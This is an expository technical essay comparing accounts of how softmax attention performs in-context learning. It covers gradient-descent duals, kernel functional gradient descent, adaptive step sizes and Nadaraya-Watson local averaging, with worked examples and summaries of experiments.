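Ren and Liu tested the equivalence on linear regression with 11 inputs and 1 output. Each prompt had N = 15 demonstrations followed by one query token. Since they could not compute an infinite feature map, they used 1,200 positive random features. Each has the form exp(w·x − ‖x‖²/2) for a random vector w. The product of the key's feature and the query's feature equals exp(k·q) on average.

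After 15 epochs of training, the dual model's prediction matched the attention layer's output exactly. The number of epochs equals the number of demonstrations, which suggests that the model trained on one demonstration at a time. Training this way would produce the same weights as one gradient step on all 15, because the gradient does not depend on W. The match was also exact on tasks with cosine and exponential functions, and for an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer.

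These matches confirm the algebra, but they are not evidence about true softmax attention. The attention layer in the experiment was a random-feature layer and the dual model used the same features, so the two would have agreed just as exactly with 12 features as with 1,200, however badly those features approximated the exponential. In a separate comparison with true softmax, Ren and Liu found that the approximation improved as they added features, but some of the larger attention weights were still inaccurate at 1,200.

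The experiment also used only one query per prompt, so it could not show that the dual model changes with the query. It did not really test in-context learning either, because Ren and Liu trained each layer on a single task, and a layer trained on one function can store that function in its weights. They used a single task because one attention layer gave disordered predictions when the task varied.

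They also tried to improve attention by correcting the flaw in the loss. Adding the penalty (α/2η)‖W‖² keeps the weights from growing without limit. In a single gradient step, it multiplies W_0 by 1 − α, so a positive α gives the query's own prompt less influence. On the linear task, however, positive α made the result worse, while negative α sped up training and ended at about the same loss as no penalty. This is the opposite of what the argument about the loss would predict, but perhaps not surprising, since a loss that falls forever is a problem for a long training run but not for a single step.

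### Gradient descent on functions

The infinite matrix W is not actually necessary. Suppose a model f(x) = W φ(x) trains on examples with inputs x_i and targets y_i, using half the squared error and a learning rate r. One gradient step adds r Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) ⊗ φ(x_i) to the weights. Multiplying this by φ(x) gives the change in the prediction for any input x, and every feature vector ends up in a dot product with another:

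f_new(x) = f(x) + r Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) K(x_i, x)

We can therefore update the function f directly, using only values of the kernel. This is functional gradient descent, and it needs no approximation even when the feature map is infinite-dimensional.

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, gave weights with which an attention layer performs this update. The tokens have the same format as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, and the query's target slot starts at zero. The layer computes attention weights by applying the kernel to the inputs, uses only the target slots as values, and subtracts r times the weighted sum from every token's target slot. After several layers, the slot of demonstration i holds the remaining error, y_i − f(x_i), and the query's slot holds −f(x), so the next layer can take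 another step with the updated errors.

A small example shows the difference from Ren and Liu's loss. With the exponential kernel, a learning rate of 0.1, and two demonstrations with inputs 1 and −1 and targets 2 and 0, the first layer gives f(x) = 0.2 exp(x). Only the first demonstration contributes to this layer, because the model's initial prediction of zero already matches the second demonstration's target. After this layer, the model predicts 0.074 at −1, so the second demonstration has an error of −0.074 and contributes to the second layer. At input 1, the prediction rises from 0.544 after one layer to 0.937 after two, toward the target of 2. Unlike the updates in Ren and Liu's theorem, these updates get smaller as the predictions improve.

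However, this construction needs specific weights and a specific token format, unlike Ren and Liu's. In particular, keys and queries must come from the same transformation of the input, so that the similarity of x_i to x_j equals that of x_j to x_i, whereas ordinary transformers learn separate matrices W_K and W_Q.

### Which kinds of attention the functional version covers

The construction works for any kernel. With the ordinary dot product, it reduces to the gradient step of von Oswald and colleagues, and with the exponential kernel, it covers the numerator of softmax attention. Cheng and colleagues state that the construction does not apply to ReLU or softmax attention, because neither is a kernel.

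ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero, is symmetric but is not a true kernel. For a true kernel, the sum Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) is the squared length of the vector Σ_i c_i φ(x_i), so it cannot be negative. For eight evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with coefficients c_i alternating between 1 and −1, the sum under ReLU attention is about −3.3.

Softmax attention isn't even symmetric. Suppose the demonstrations have inputs 0, 1 and 2. A query at 0 gives the demonstration at 1 a weight of 0.33, but a query at 1 gives the demonstration at 0 a weight of 0.09. The exponential of the score is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the denominator.

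For softmax, Cheng and colleagues derive the same update with an extra factor τ(x) = 1/Σ_j K(x, x_j) in front of the sum. They describe the two algorithms as very similar, differing only in this factor. Ren and Liu called the same factor a constant, but it depends on the query.

Their own experiments suggest that it matters. They generated targets with a known kernel, using inputs of length 1, and trained transformers with linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax attention. Among the non-softmax models, the most accurate attention was generally the one that matched the kernel used to generate the targets. On data from the exponential kernel, three-layer softmax models beat three-layer exponential models when the prompt had six or more demonstrations. The advantage almost disappeared with six or more layers and 14 demonstrations. With six demonstrations and at least five layers, exponential attention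 was the most accurate.

Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax implements an algorithm that needs fewer steps but uses the data less efficiently. If the denominator acted as a fixed learning rate, training could have adjusted for it in either kind of model, and the two should perform about equally well.

They also prove two theorems that apply to softmax and ReLU. Under certain symmetry assumptions about the data, the gradient of the training loss is zero at some weights of nearly the same form as in their construction, so training can stop there. In most of their experiments, trained models moved toward the predicted weights. When the attention function is a kernel and the layer leaves the inputs unchanged, such weights carry out functional gradient descent. When the function is softmax, weights of the same form carry out the update that contains τ(x), which is not an ordinary gradient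 step.

### Categorical outputs

Language models predict tokens from a fixed vocabulary, not numbers. Wang, Convertino and colleagues (2025), in *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, extended functional gradient descent to this case. Each category c has an embedding vector w_c, and the model gives it a probability proportional to exp(w_c·f(x)). Gradient descent on the usual loss for classification, the cross-entropy, leads to the update

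f_new(x) = f(x) + (α/N) Σ_i (w_{y_i} − E_i[w]) K(x_i, x)

Here w_{y_i} is the embedding of the correct category for demonstration i, and E_i[w] is the average of all category embeddings, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The learning rate α/N is the same for every query, so this update does not include the denominator of the attention over demonstrations.

A softmax denominator appears elsewhere in the construction. Computing E_i[w] means averaging the vectors w_c with weights proportional to exp(w_c·f(x_i)), which is softmax attention with f(x_i) as the query and the embeddings as both keys and values. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second attention layer after each gradient step to recompute these averages. The denominator in that layer is part of the gradient of the loss. It makes the category probabilities add up to one and is unrelated to how similar the query is to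 the demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues note that a kernel must be symmetric, while softmax attention in most transformers is not. Like Cheng and colleagues, they extend their theory to softmax by showing that the gradient-based weights are a stationary point of training.

They tested the architecture on image classification. Each prompt contained ten labeled images from each of five classes that the model had never seen in training. With two or three gradient steps, the model was about as accurate as a linear classifier trained separately for each prompt. This is good evidence that functional gradient descent can solve realistic tasks from a prompt, but not that ordinary transformers solve them this way.

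They also trained a one-layer version on children's stories and had GPT-4o grade its endings for 200 unfinished stories. With a feedforward layer added, it scored almost as well as a one-layer transformer, despite having about 8,000 parameters in its attention weights compared with the transformer's 6 million. This version used softmax, but its keys and queries depended only on the positions of the tokens, not the words. The denominator D was therefore the same for all stories of a given length, so one softmax layer performs a kernel gradient step whose learning rate does not depend on the demonstrations. But such a layer cannot search the prompt for a relevant word, which is much of what attention does in an ordinary language model.

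## The view that the denominator is an adaptive step size

The kernel account does not explain the factor 1/Z(q), which multiplies the summed contribution of the demonstrations and changes with the query. In gradient descent, the number in that position is the learning rate, and Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh interpret the factor this way in *Softmax ≥ Linear*. They show that on a classification task, a softmax attention layer can compute one kernel gradient step with a learning rate that adapts to the prompt, and they test whether the adaptation helps. The difficulty is that this rate, unlike an ordinary learning rate, depends on the test input.

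### A gradient step for classification

Each of the n demonstrations has an input x_i of length 1 and a one-hot label y_i over C classes. The model computes one logit per class and converts the logits into probabilities with a softmax separate from the one in attention. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is p_i − y_i, where p_i holds the predicted probabilities for demonstration i. With the loss averaged over the demonstrations, one step of functional gradient descent is therefore

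f_new(x) = f(x) + (η/n) Σ_i (y_i − p_i) K(x_i, x)

If f starts at zero, every entry of p_i is 1/C. These entries change all the logits for x by the same amount, and adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. We can therefore drop them:

f_new(x) = (η/n) Σ_i y_i K(x_i, x)

For K, Dragutinović and colleagues use the RBF kernel, exp(−‖x_i − x‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls with distance. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 x_i·x, so the kernel is an exponential of the dot product times a constant:

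f_new(x) = (η/n) e^(−1/σ²) Σ_i y_i exp(x_i·x/σ²)

A softmax attention layer that uses the labels as values, multiplied by a constant c, outputs

c Σ_i y_i exp(x_i·x/σ²) / Σ_j exp(x_j·x/σ²)

The two expressions are equal if the learning rate is

η(X) = c n e^(1/σ²) / Σ_j exp(x_j·x/σ²)

Here X is the prompt, although the formula also contains the query x. The formula simplifies to c divided by the average of K(x_j, x) over the demonstrations, so the rate is low when many demonstrations lie near the query and high when few do.

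### What the assumptions do

The argument depends heavily on the assumption of zero initial weights. With any other starting function, p_i would differ between demonstrations, and W_V could not produce it, because p_i is a nonlinear function of x_i. Starting from zero also removes the zero-shot term, which the denominator would otherwise rescale along with the update.

It also makes the choice of loss less important. Half the squared error between the logits and the one-hot labels would give error signals of y_i − 0 = y_i, and therefore the same step. The layer's formula is thus not evidence that the layer minimizes cross-entropy in particular.

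The kernel gradient step works for inputs of any length, since the exponential of a dot product is always a kernel. But the claim that the rate measures how crowded the query's surroundings are requires inputs of length 1. In the three-token example, the keys are 1, 1 and −1, which all have length 1. The rate 1/Z(q) is 0.172 at q = 1, where two keys lie, and 0.290 at q = −1, where only one lies. Consistent with the claim, the rate is lower where there are more keys.

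At q = 2, 1/Z(q) drops to 0.067, although the query has moved away from all three keys. If we compute the same outputs with the RBF kernel (and σ = 1), the step size goes up instead:

| | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential kernel: weighted sum of values | 8.15 | 22.17 |
| Exponential kernel: step size | 0.172 | 0.067 |
| RBF kernel: weighted sum of values | 3.00 | 1.82 |
| RBF kernel: step size | 0.468 | 0.817 |
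| Output with either kernel | 1.405 | 1.486 |

The two kernels differ by a factor that depends on the length of the query, and we can count that factor as part of the similarity or as part of the step size. Unless all queries have the same length, which query gets the larger step depends on that choice. Dragutinović and colleagues justify the assumption of equal length by pointing to layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each token's representation. But it acts before W_K and W_Q, so the keys and queries of an ordinary transformer can still differ in length.

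The formula also leaves out the query's own token, though in an ordinary transformer a token attends to itself. The query's label slot is zero, so its token adds nothing to the sum of values, but it adds e^(1/σ²) to the denominator, as much as a demonstration at the same position would. The rate then becomes c n / (1 + Σ_j K(x_j, x)), which cannot exceed c n, however isolated the query is.

### Whether trained layers compute this step

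To find out what layers learn, Dragutinović and colleagues trained single attention layers with one head on an artificial task. For each prompt, they drew five class vectors at random from the unit sphere and labeled each data point with the class of the nearest class vector. The layer received 100 demonstrations, 20 per class, but not the class vectors. Memorizing the class vectors would not help, because they changed with every prompt.

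They compared the trained softmax layer with the constructed step, whose c and σ they chose by searching over 100 values of each. In five dimensions, the two had almost the same loss and gave almost the same probability to the correct class on each prompt. Their predictions also changed in nearly the same way when the query changed slightly. The match was slightly worse in ten dimensions, where c was still growing at the end of training. Linear attention layers matched an ordinary gradient step on a linear classifier equally well.

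The trained weight matrices also looked like the construction, in which one multiple of the identity matrix compares the inputs and another copies the labels, so Dragutinović and colleagues could read c and σ directly from the weights. In three dimensions, they found c = 7.15 and a width equivalent to σ² = 0.091. At that width, a demonstration 25 degrees away from the query gets 36% as much weight as one that coincides with the query. The formula reproduced the layer's predictions well with these two values and did clearly worse with slightly different ones.

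This is good evidence that training reduces the layer to two numbers, but not that the denominator is a learning rate, because the constructed step is a softmax attention layer written in another form. Any other description of the same formula would match the trained layer just as closely.

Some layers learned a different solution, which Dragutinović and colleagues call elimination. These layers attend to the demonstrations farthest from the query and subtract their labels. This happened in a minority of runs, more often when there were few classes. The gradient reading does not cover elimination, because weights that grow with distance, such as exp(−x_i·x), do not come from a kernel. For a kernel k, the double sum Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) is never negative, but with k(x_i, x_j) = exp(−x_i·x_j), two opposite unit vectors with coefficients 1 and −1 give about −4.7.

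The learned step can also disappear during training. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a feedforward network after the attention layer and reused the same 16 sets of class vectors throughout training, so the model could memorize them. Accuracy on new class vectors rose and then declined. The attention weights resembled the construction when accuracy peaked, but no longer did by the end of training.

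### Separating the width from the rate

Softmax attention has two possible advantages over linear attention on this task: a kernel whose width training can adjust, and the adaptive rate. To separate them, Dragutinović and colleagues compared four models in two dimensions, with prompts of different lengths:

| Model | Kernel | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Plain dot product | Fixed | Clearly worse than full softmax |
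| Softmax with σ² = 1 | Exponential, width not adjusted | Adaptive | Not much help from the adaptive rate |
| Kernel gradient descent | RBF, best width found by search | Fixed | Accuracy close to full softmax, but higher loss |
| Full softmax attention | Exponential, width learned | Adaptive | Best |

Linear attention performed worst on classes that occupy small, crowded parts of the circle. Many nearby demonstrations from another class can outweigh even a demonstration that coincides with the query, unless the kernel is narrow.

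Kernel gradient descent is about as accurate as softmax, which follows from the algebra. When the logits start at zero, the learning rate multiplies all of them by the same positive number, so it cannot change which one is largest. For a given width, a fixed rate and an adaptive rate therefore always choose the same class. In this setting, the denominator can only change the prediction's confidence, which affects the loss but not the accuracy.

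The result for σ² = 1 is weaker evidence than it seems. At that width, the closest possible demonstration gets only e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the farthest, so the denominator varies much less between queries than it does with a narrow kernel, and the adaptive rate is close to a fixed one. The experiments also didn't include a model with σ² = 1 and a fixed rate. Linear attention is an imperfect substitute because its kernel also differs.

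### Crowded and empty surroundings

The rate changes how confident the prediction is. With softmax attention, the logits always add up to c, because the adaptive rate turns the sum over labels into a weighted average. With a fixed rate, their sum grows with the total similarity between the query and the demonstrations.

Take five classes, c = 7.15, and a fixed rate that gives logits with the same total at a typical query. One query has a third of the typical total similarity, and all its neighbors belong to one class. Another has three times the typical similarity, with the weight split 60 to 40 between two classes. The probabilities of the favored class are:

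| | Few neighbors, one class | Many neighbors, split 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 73.0% | 98.6% |
| Adaptive rate | 99.7% | 78.1% |

The fixed rate makes the model underconfident in the easy case and far too confident in the hard one. Raising the rate would worsen the hard case and lowering it would worsen the easy one, which is why a search for the best fixed rate ends in a compromise with higher loss.

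An appendix to *Softmax ≥ Linear* confirms this with an experiment in two dimensions. From 10,000 prompts, Dragutinović and colleagues kept the 3,996 whose demonstrations were clearly concentrated on one side of the circle. In each prompt, they placed one query in the most crowded of 50 positions and another in the least crowded. The best learning rate differed between the two groups of queries. A single fixed rate fell between the two best rates, while the adaptive rate could adjust for the difference. The loss was also lower for queries in the least crowded positions, where one class usually dominates. Because the queries were chosen as extremes, the adaptive rate probably helps less for a typical query.

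Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that the adaptive rate lowers the model's confidence where the task is hard, because a crowded neighborhood is likely to contain several classes. Algebraically, however, the lower rate only cancels the larger sum.

A query with many neighbors from a single class gets the same 99.7% confidence as one with few. Confidence under softmax therefore depends on how much the neighbors agree, and crowding matters only because crowded neighbors tend to disagree more.

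Dragutinović and colleagues found that adaptive rates improved most on fixed ones in two and three dimensions, where the best kernel is narrow and the denominator varies most relative to its mean. The keys of language models have many more dimensions, but they may also cluster far more than random points on a sphere, so it is unclear how much the denominators vary in these models.

### Step sizes that depend only on the training data

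Adaptive step sizes are common, and many of them involve a denominator. One of the oldest belongs to the normalized least-mean-squares rule, which dates from 1967 and trains linear filters in signal processing. The plain rule changes the weights by μ e x, where x is the training input, e is the error and μ is the step size. The normalized rule divides this change by the squared length of x:

w_new = w + μ e x / ‖x‖²

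Kalluri and Arce (1999), in *A General Class of Nonlinear Normalized Adaptive Filtering Algorithms*, derive the denominator by choosing the step size that minimizes the squared error after the update. Suppose there is a single weight of 1, the input is 2, and the target is 6, so the error is 4. A plain step with μ = 1 moves the weight to 1 + 4 × 2 = 9, and the output overshoots to 18. The normalized step moves the weight to 1 + 8/4 = 3, which gives the target output of 6.

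This denominator contains only the training input, so the new weight can be computed before any test input arrives and used for every test input. The denominator also varies between training examples, whereas softmax attention scales every demonstration by the same factor, which changes with the query.

For filters that are linear in a longer vector of features, Kalluri and Arce divide by the squared length of that vector. With a feature map φ, the squared length is φ(x_i)·φ(x_i) = K(x_i, x_i), which equals 1 for every input under the RBF kernel. Normalized least mean squares would therefore give a constant step size in the same model where softmax gives a variable one.

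A layer in a language model can also use a denominator of this kind. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Longhorn*, designed a replacement for attention that stores the prompt in a matrix S. For each new token, the layer chooses the S that stays close to the old matrix while mapping the token's key k close to its value v. A parameter β determines how much the new token counts. The exact solution is a gradient step on the squared error:

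S_new = S + ε (v − S k) ⊗ k, where ε = β / (1 + β k·k)

With β = 1, the example above gives a step size of 1/5 and a new weight of 2.6. As β grows, the step approaches the normalized rule with μ = 1. The layer applies S to the query only after the update, so it uses the same matrix for every query. In practice, Liu and colleagues simplify the update so that it runs efficiently in parallel. After training on 100 billion tokens, their model with 1.3 billion parameters outperformed Mamba, a leading design of the same type.

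The softmax denominator can be a step size that doesn't depend on a test input if the attention query contains something other than that input. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a construction in which the token being updated holds a classifier's current weight vector θ. Each softmax layer then moves θ along the gradient of the loss on the demonstrations, divided by that loss.

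An exponential loss shows why softmax suits this purpose. With labels y_i of 1 or −1, let L(θ) = Σ_i exp(−y_i x_i·θ). Then

−∇L(θ) / L(θ) = Σ_i y_i x_i exp(−y_i x_i·θ) / Σ_j exp(−y_j x_j·θ)

The right side is softmax attention with query θ, keys −y_i x_i and values y_i x_i, and its denominator is the loss. The step gets longer relative to the gradient as the loss falls, and the resulting θ can classify any input. So a softmax denominator can be an adaptive step size in the ordinary sense, but only when the layer has these queries, keys and values.

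### A new fit for every query

One can reply that some established learning methods also fit a new model for each query. Locally weighted regression gives more weight to training examples near the query, fits a linear model to them, makes one prediction and discards the model. Transductive methods use the test inputs during training. Dragutinović and colleagues note that their rate somewhat resembles non-parametric algorithms, which keep the training examples instead of summarizing them in a fixed set of weights.

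The reply shows that a learning rate that depends on the query is compatible with learning from the demonstrations. But accepting it means giving up the claim that made the gradient reading substantive, which is that the demonstrations produce a single update that applies to every query. A local learner instead repeats its procedure for each query.

Softmax attention is a mild case, because the update has the same direction for every query and only its length differs. For classification from zero weights, one could keep a single update with a fixed rate and treat 1/Z(q) as a later adjustment of confidence, since the chosen class is the same either way. In regression, the length matters much more because it changes the predicted value.

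### Rate or loss

Ren and Liu put the factor 1/Z(q) in the loss, and Dragutinović and colleagues put it in the learning rate. To compare the two choices, take a loss that is linear in the weights, with a scale a:

L = −a Σ_i v_i·W φ(k_i)

A gradient step with learning rate r changes the weights by

ΔW = r a Σ_i v_i ⊗ φ(k_i)

The update depends on the learning rate r and the loss scale a only through their product r a, which must be 0.172 in the three-token example at q = 1. A rate of 1 with a loss scale of 0.172 gives the same weights as a rate of 0.172 with a loss scale of 1, so the two cannot be distinguished from the layer's output. Where to put the factor is therefore a convention. Either way, the training step depends on the query, which is the test input, through the loss or the rate.

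The same freedom exists for any loss, because multiplying a loss by a number multiplies its gradient by that number. But squared error has a minimum along the direction of the step, so some step lengths are better than others, and the denominator in normalized least mean squares comes from that minimum. A linear loss keeps falling however far the weights move, so there is no reason to prefer a length of 1/Z(q). Cross-entropy can have a best step length, but Dragutinović and colleagues find η(X) by setting the gradient step equal to softmax attention, not by solving for that length.

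Even this convention fails with several layers, because each demonstration token has its own denominator. In the softmax update that Cheng and colleagues derived, the errors that enter the second layer therefore come from steps of different lengths. Unless all the denominators are equal, no single learning rate or loss scale, even one chosen for a particular query, makes the whole computation gradient descent on one model.

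## The view that softmax attention is a local average, not a weight update

A squared-error loss determines the step length 1/Z(q), but only if the step moves the prediction for one query and not a weight matrix. This leads to the view that the demonstrations do not update a model. Attention stores them and, for each query, averages the values whose keys are most similar to it.

### The Nadaraya-Watson estimator

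Statisticians have used such averages since 1964, when Nadaraya and Watson each published a way to predict y at a new point x from stored examples (x_i, y_i):

prediction(x) = Σ_i y_i K(x_i, x) / Σ_j K(x_j, x)

K again measures similarity, and statisticians call its width the bandwidth. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the estimator an early precursor of attention. If the x_i are keys, the y_i are values, and the similarity is exp(k·q), the formula is softmax attention.

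Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, derive the estimator from the expected value of y given x, which requires dividing by the probability density of x. The denominator, Σ_j K(x_j, x), estimates that density up to a constant.

Cheng and colleagues had to exclude softmax from their construction because its weights are not symmetric. The Nadaraya-Watson estimator does not require symmetric weights, and Sun and colleagues note that statisticians of that period often used asymmetric kernels.

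However, the average is only local under a further condition, which follows from expanding the squared distance:

exp(−‖k − q‖²/2) = exp(k·q) exp(−‖k‖²/2) exp(−‖q‖²/2)

The factor that contains only q cancels in the division, but the factor that contains only k cancels only if all keys have the same length. Suppose a query at 1 attends to keys at 1 and 3. The scores are 1 and 3, so the key at 3 gets 7.4 times the weight of the key that coincides with the query.

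Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, conclude that softmax attention is a proper local estimator only if the model rescales keys and queries to length 1. Some large models already do this to stabilize training. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) also assumes this rescaling. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, consider it not strictly necessary, because the extra factor that remains without it can encode position. That may be useful to a model, but without the rescaling, softmax attention can give more weight to long keys than to keys close to the query.

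### The loss that softmax attention minimizes

For a fixed query, let the constant c be a candidate output, and penalize its squared distance from each value in proportion to the exponential weight:

L(c) = ½ Σ_i exp(k_i·q) ‖v_i − c‖²

∂L/∂c = Z(q) c − Σ_i v_i exp(k_i·q)

The gradient is zero when c equals Σ_i v_i exp(k_i·q) / Z(q), which is the softmax output. This holds for keys of any length.

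Differentiating again shows that the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its gradient changes with c, is Z(q) in every direction. If c* is the softmax output, a gradient step of size r from c_0 leads to a point c_1 with

c_1 − c* = (1 − r Z(q)) (c_0 − c*)

A step of size 1/Z(q) makes the right side zero, so it reaches the minimum from any starting point. In the three-token example at q = 1, Z(q) is 5.80 and the weighted sum of values is 8.15:

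| Start c_0 | Gradient | Change in c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.15 | +1.405 | 1.405 |
| 10 | 49.89 | −8.595 | 1.405 |

Half this step size would take c from 10 to 5.70, and twice it would overshoot to −7.19. With the linear loss, 1/Z(q) was a convention, but here it is the best possible step size because it is the inverse of the curvature. However, the step changes only the prediction for one query.

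This loss also explains why the demonstration with value 0 lowers the softmax output. In the local fit, that demonstration is evidence that the answer near its key is 0, so it lowers any positive c.

### Two kinds of learner

Sun and colleagues design layers whose memory is a small model, which each layer trains on the prompt while processing it. If this model is a weight matrix W that starts at zero, one gradient step of a suitable size on the squared error over all tokens gives linear attention, as the dual form implies. In a language model with 125 million parameters, this layer and linear attention both reached a perplexity of 15.23.

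A single step was also a weak way to train W. In a later variant of the layer, Sun and colleagues computed the gradients at weights updated every 16 tokens, instead of using the starting weights for all 2,048. Perplexity fell from 14.05 to 12.35.

Sun and colleagues could not obtain softmax attention from a weight matrix in this way, so they used the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. This estimator is nonparametric, so it has no W to train. It stores a list of keys and values, and reading a token only adds an entry. To cover both cases, they define a learner as anything with a method for training and a method for prediction. Softmax attention qualifies, but only because saving an example counts as training.

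Wang, Shi and Fox describe both kinds of attention as regression on the keys and values in the prompt, which they call test-time regression. Each layer is then defined by how much weight it gives each example, what kind of function it fits, and how it finds the fit. *Nested Learning* (2025) also treats softmax attention as the nonparametric solution to a regression problem. In the three-token example, the choices work out as follows:

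| | Linear attention | Exponential weights, no denominator | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of example i | 1 | 1 | exp(k_i·q) |
| Function fitted | W k | W φ(k) | constant c |
| Output at q = 1 | 3 | 8.15 | 1.405 |
| Output of the exact fit | 1 | 1.5 | 1.405 |

Only softmax attention solves its regression problem exactly. An exact fit for linear attention would require inverting the curvature matrix Σ_i k_i ⊗ k_i, but linear attention treats this matrix as the identity. In the example the curvature is 3, so a step of size 1 from W = 0 overshoots the minimum at W = 1 and ends at W = 3, which raises half the squared error from 2.5 to 7.

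A smaller learning rate would solve the problem in one dimension, but when keys have more dimensions, the curvature usually differs between directions and no single rate works for all of them. The loss for fitting a constant has the same curvature in every direction, so dividing by one number, Z(q), is enough. This is a good reason to associate the denominator with a local constant fit, which requires this division.

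Wang, Shi and Fox also compared layers with no trained parameters on a sequence of 64-dimensional vectors whose dynamics changed after the first quarter. Each layer had to predict the next vector. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys were unlike the new queries and got little weight. An exact linear fit kept a high error after the change because it weighted old and new examples equally, and linear attention did worst. The task suits local methods, but it shows that a local average can discount outdated examples that still affect a single matrix fitted to the whole sequence.

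### Where a local average goes wrong

Zuo and colleagues compare how the errors of a linear fit and a local average change as the number of examples n grows. If the true function is not linear, the error of the linear fit never vanishes. The mean squared error of a local average with the best bandwidth falls at least as fast as n^(−3/(d+3)), where d is the number of components in a key. But with d = 64, a thousand times as many examples would lower this bound by only 27%. The guarantee is therefore weak for language models unless their keys vary mainly in a few directions.

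Local averages are also biased at the edge of the data, where all the neighbors lie on one side. Suppose three examples at 0, 1 and 2 have values equal to their positions, and the kernel is RBF with σ = 1. At the query 2, the average is 1.50 rather than 2, because the other two examples have lower values.

Zuo and colleagues propose local linear attention as an alternative. It fits c + B(k − q) around each query, where B is a matrix of slopes, and outputs c. In the example, the keys lie 0.50 below the query on average and the slope is 1, so the correction adds 0.50 and gives the right answer.

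They tested the layers on sequences of 1,024 examples divided into segments, each with its own linear function. In the first segment, an exact linear fit had the lowest error. After the function changed, local linear attention did best. Softmax attention adapted to new segments but did not improve as it saw more examples within a segment. This is consistent with the earlier finding that linear attention suits linear regression better, since a local average ignores the fact that all the examples follow the same linear function.

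Zuo, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Parallax*, replaced the compute-heavy fit for each query with a learned correction to softmax attention and pretrained language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Perplexity was consistently lower than with softmax attention, including when they compared models with the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. But the advantage depended on the Muon optimizer. With the more common AdamW, the two designs performed about equally well, so the result is only moderate evidence that the bias of local averages harms language models.

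### What pretraining teaches the layer

If softmax attention only averages stored values, it has to learn during pretraining which demonstrations count as near. Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, studied this in a single attention head that gives demonstration i a weight proportional to exp(x_i·M x), where M is a learned matrix. A large M puts most of the weight on the closest demonstrations. A small M spreads the weight over a wide window, which averages out noise in the values but includes distant demonstrations, where the function may be very different.

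The best window therefore depends on how fast the function can change. Collins and colleagues measure this rate by the function's Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope between any two points. For functions made of two linear pieces, they prove that the best scale for M is between order Λ^(1/(d+2)) and order Λ^(2/(d+2)), where Λ = nL²/σ², n is the number of demonstrations, d is the number of input dimensions, and σ² is the noise variance. The window narrows as functions get steeper or demonstrations more numerous, and widens as noise increases. Trained heads followed all three trends on five-dimensional inputs.

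Collins and colleagues then tested heads on kinds of functions that were absent from pretraining. Heads pretrained on linear functions predicted cosine functions of the same steepness about as well as heads pretrained on those cosines. Heads pretrained on cosines ten times steeper or ten times flatter did much worse. The heads had evidently learned the functions' steepness rather than their shape.

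Linear attention cannot adjust a window, because multiplying M by a constant multiplies every weight by the same constant. Collins and colleagues prove that its loss on the two-piece functions stays at least of order L², no matter how many demonstrations it gets.

However, the window comes from the exponential, and the kernel gradient step in *Softmax ≥ Linear* also has an adjustable width. The results of Collins and colleagues are therefore strong evidence against dropping the exponential, but not for preferring a local average to a kernel gradient step with an adaptive rate. They also apply only to a single layer, whereas in a deeper model each layer changes the inputs that the next one compares.

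Language models also provide some evidence for this view. In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove that Bayesian inference from a prompt approaches a Nadaraya-Watson average as the number of demonstrations grows, and they find that attention and internal features in language models behave like such an average. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports reconstructing a model's predictions from its attention weights with high accuracy. But the step-size view uses the same attention weights, so the reconstruction would succeed if either view were correct.

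### One output, two learners

The step-size view and the local view give the same output for every query, Σ_i v_i exp(k_i·q) multiplied by 1/Z(q), but they differ in what is learned. In the step-size view, the demonstrations update a function f defined on all inputs, through a kernel gradient step with a learning rate that adapts to the context. In the local view, the layer fits a constant c for one query and then discards it.

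The kernel gradient step and the local fit also compute errors differently. A kernel gradient step on the squared error compares each value with the current prediction at that demonstration's own key, v_i − f(k_i), while the local fit compares it with the current prediction for the query, v_i − c. The two agree if f starts at zero or any other constant. If f starts as f(x) = x, a kernel gradient step with rate 1/Z(q) gives 1.532 at q = 1 in the three-token example, while the local fit still gives 1.405. The local view therefore does not need the step-size view's assumption about the starting function.

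Suppose a second query, q = 2, arrives with the same demonstrations. On the step-size view, the update keeps its direction and only the rate changes. On the local view, the layer fits a new constant with new weights, and nothing carries over from the first query. The two views differ only in what carries over, and both give an output of 1.486, so measuring outputs cannot decide between them.

The local view overstates its case if it implies that the demonstrations leave nothing behind except a list. The denominator is itself linear attention over features, with every value set to 1:

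Z(q) = (Σ_j φ(k_j))·φ(q)

Softmax attention is therefore the output of one trained linear layer divided by the output of another. In the example, their weights are 3φ(1) and 2φ(1) + φ(−1), and the prompt determines both before any query arrives. Each layer is a weight update, but dividing one output by the other is not. A computer can store the full list of keys and values, but only an approximation of these two layers.

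## How accurately a finite feature map can reproduce softmax

The two linear layers whose quotient is softmax attention both act on an infinite list of features. A finite feature map replaces that list with m numbers, which gives a new attention layer whose output is the quotient of

numerator(q) = (Σ_i v_i ⊗ φ(k_i)) φ(q)

denominator(q) = (Σ_j φ(k_j))·φ(q)

Researchers build such layers mainly for speed. Softmax attention compares every query with every key, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. In the formula for these layers, neither sum in parentheses contains the query, so a computer can calculate both once and reuse them for every query.

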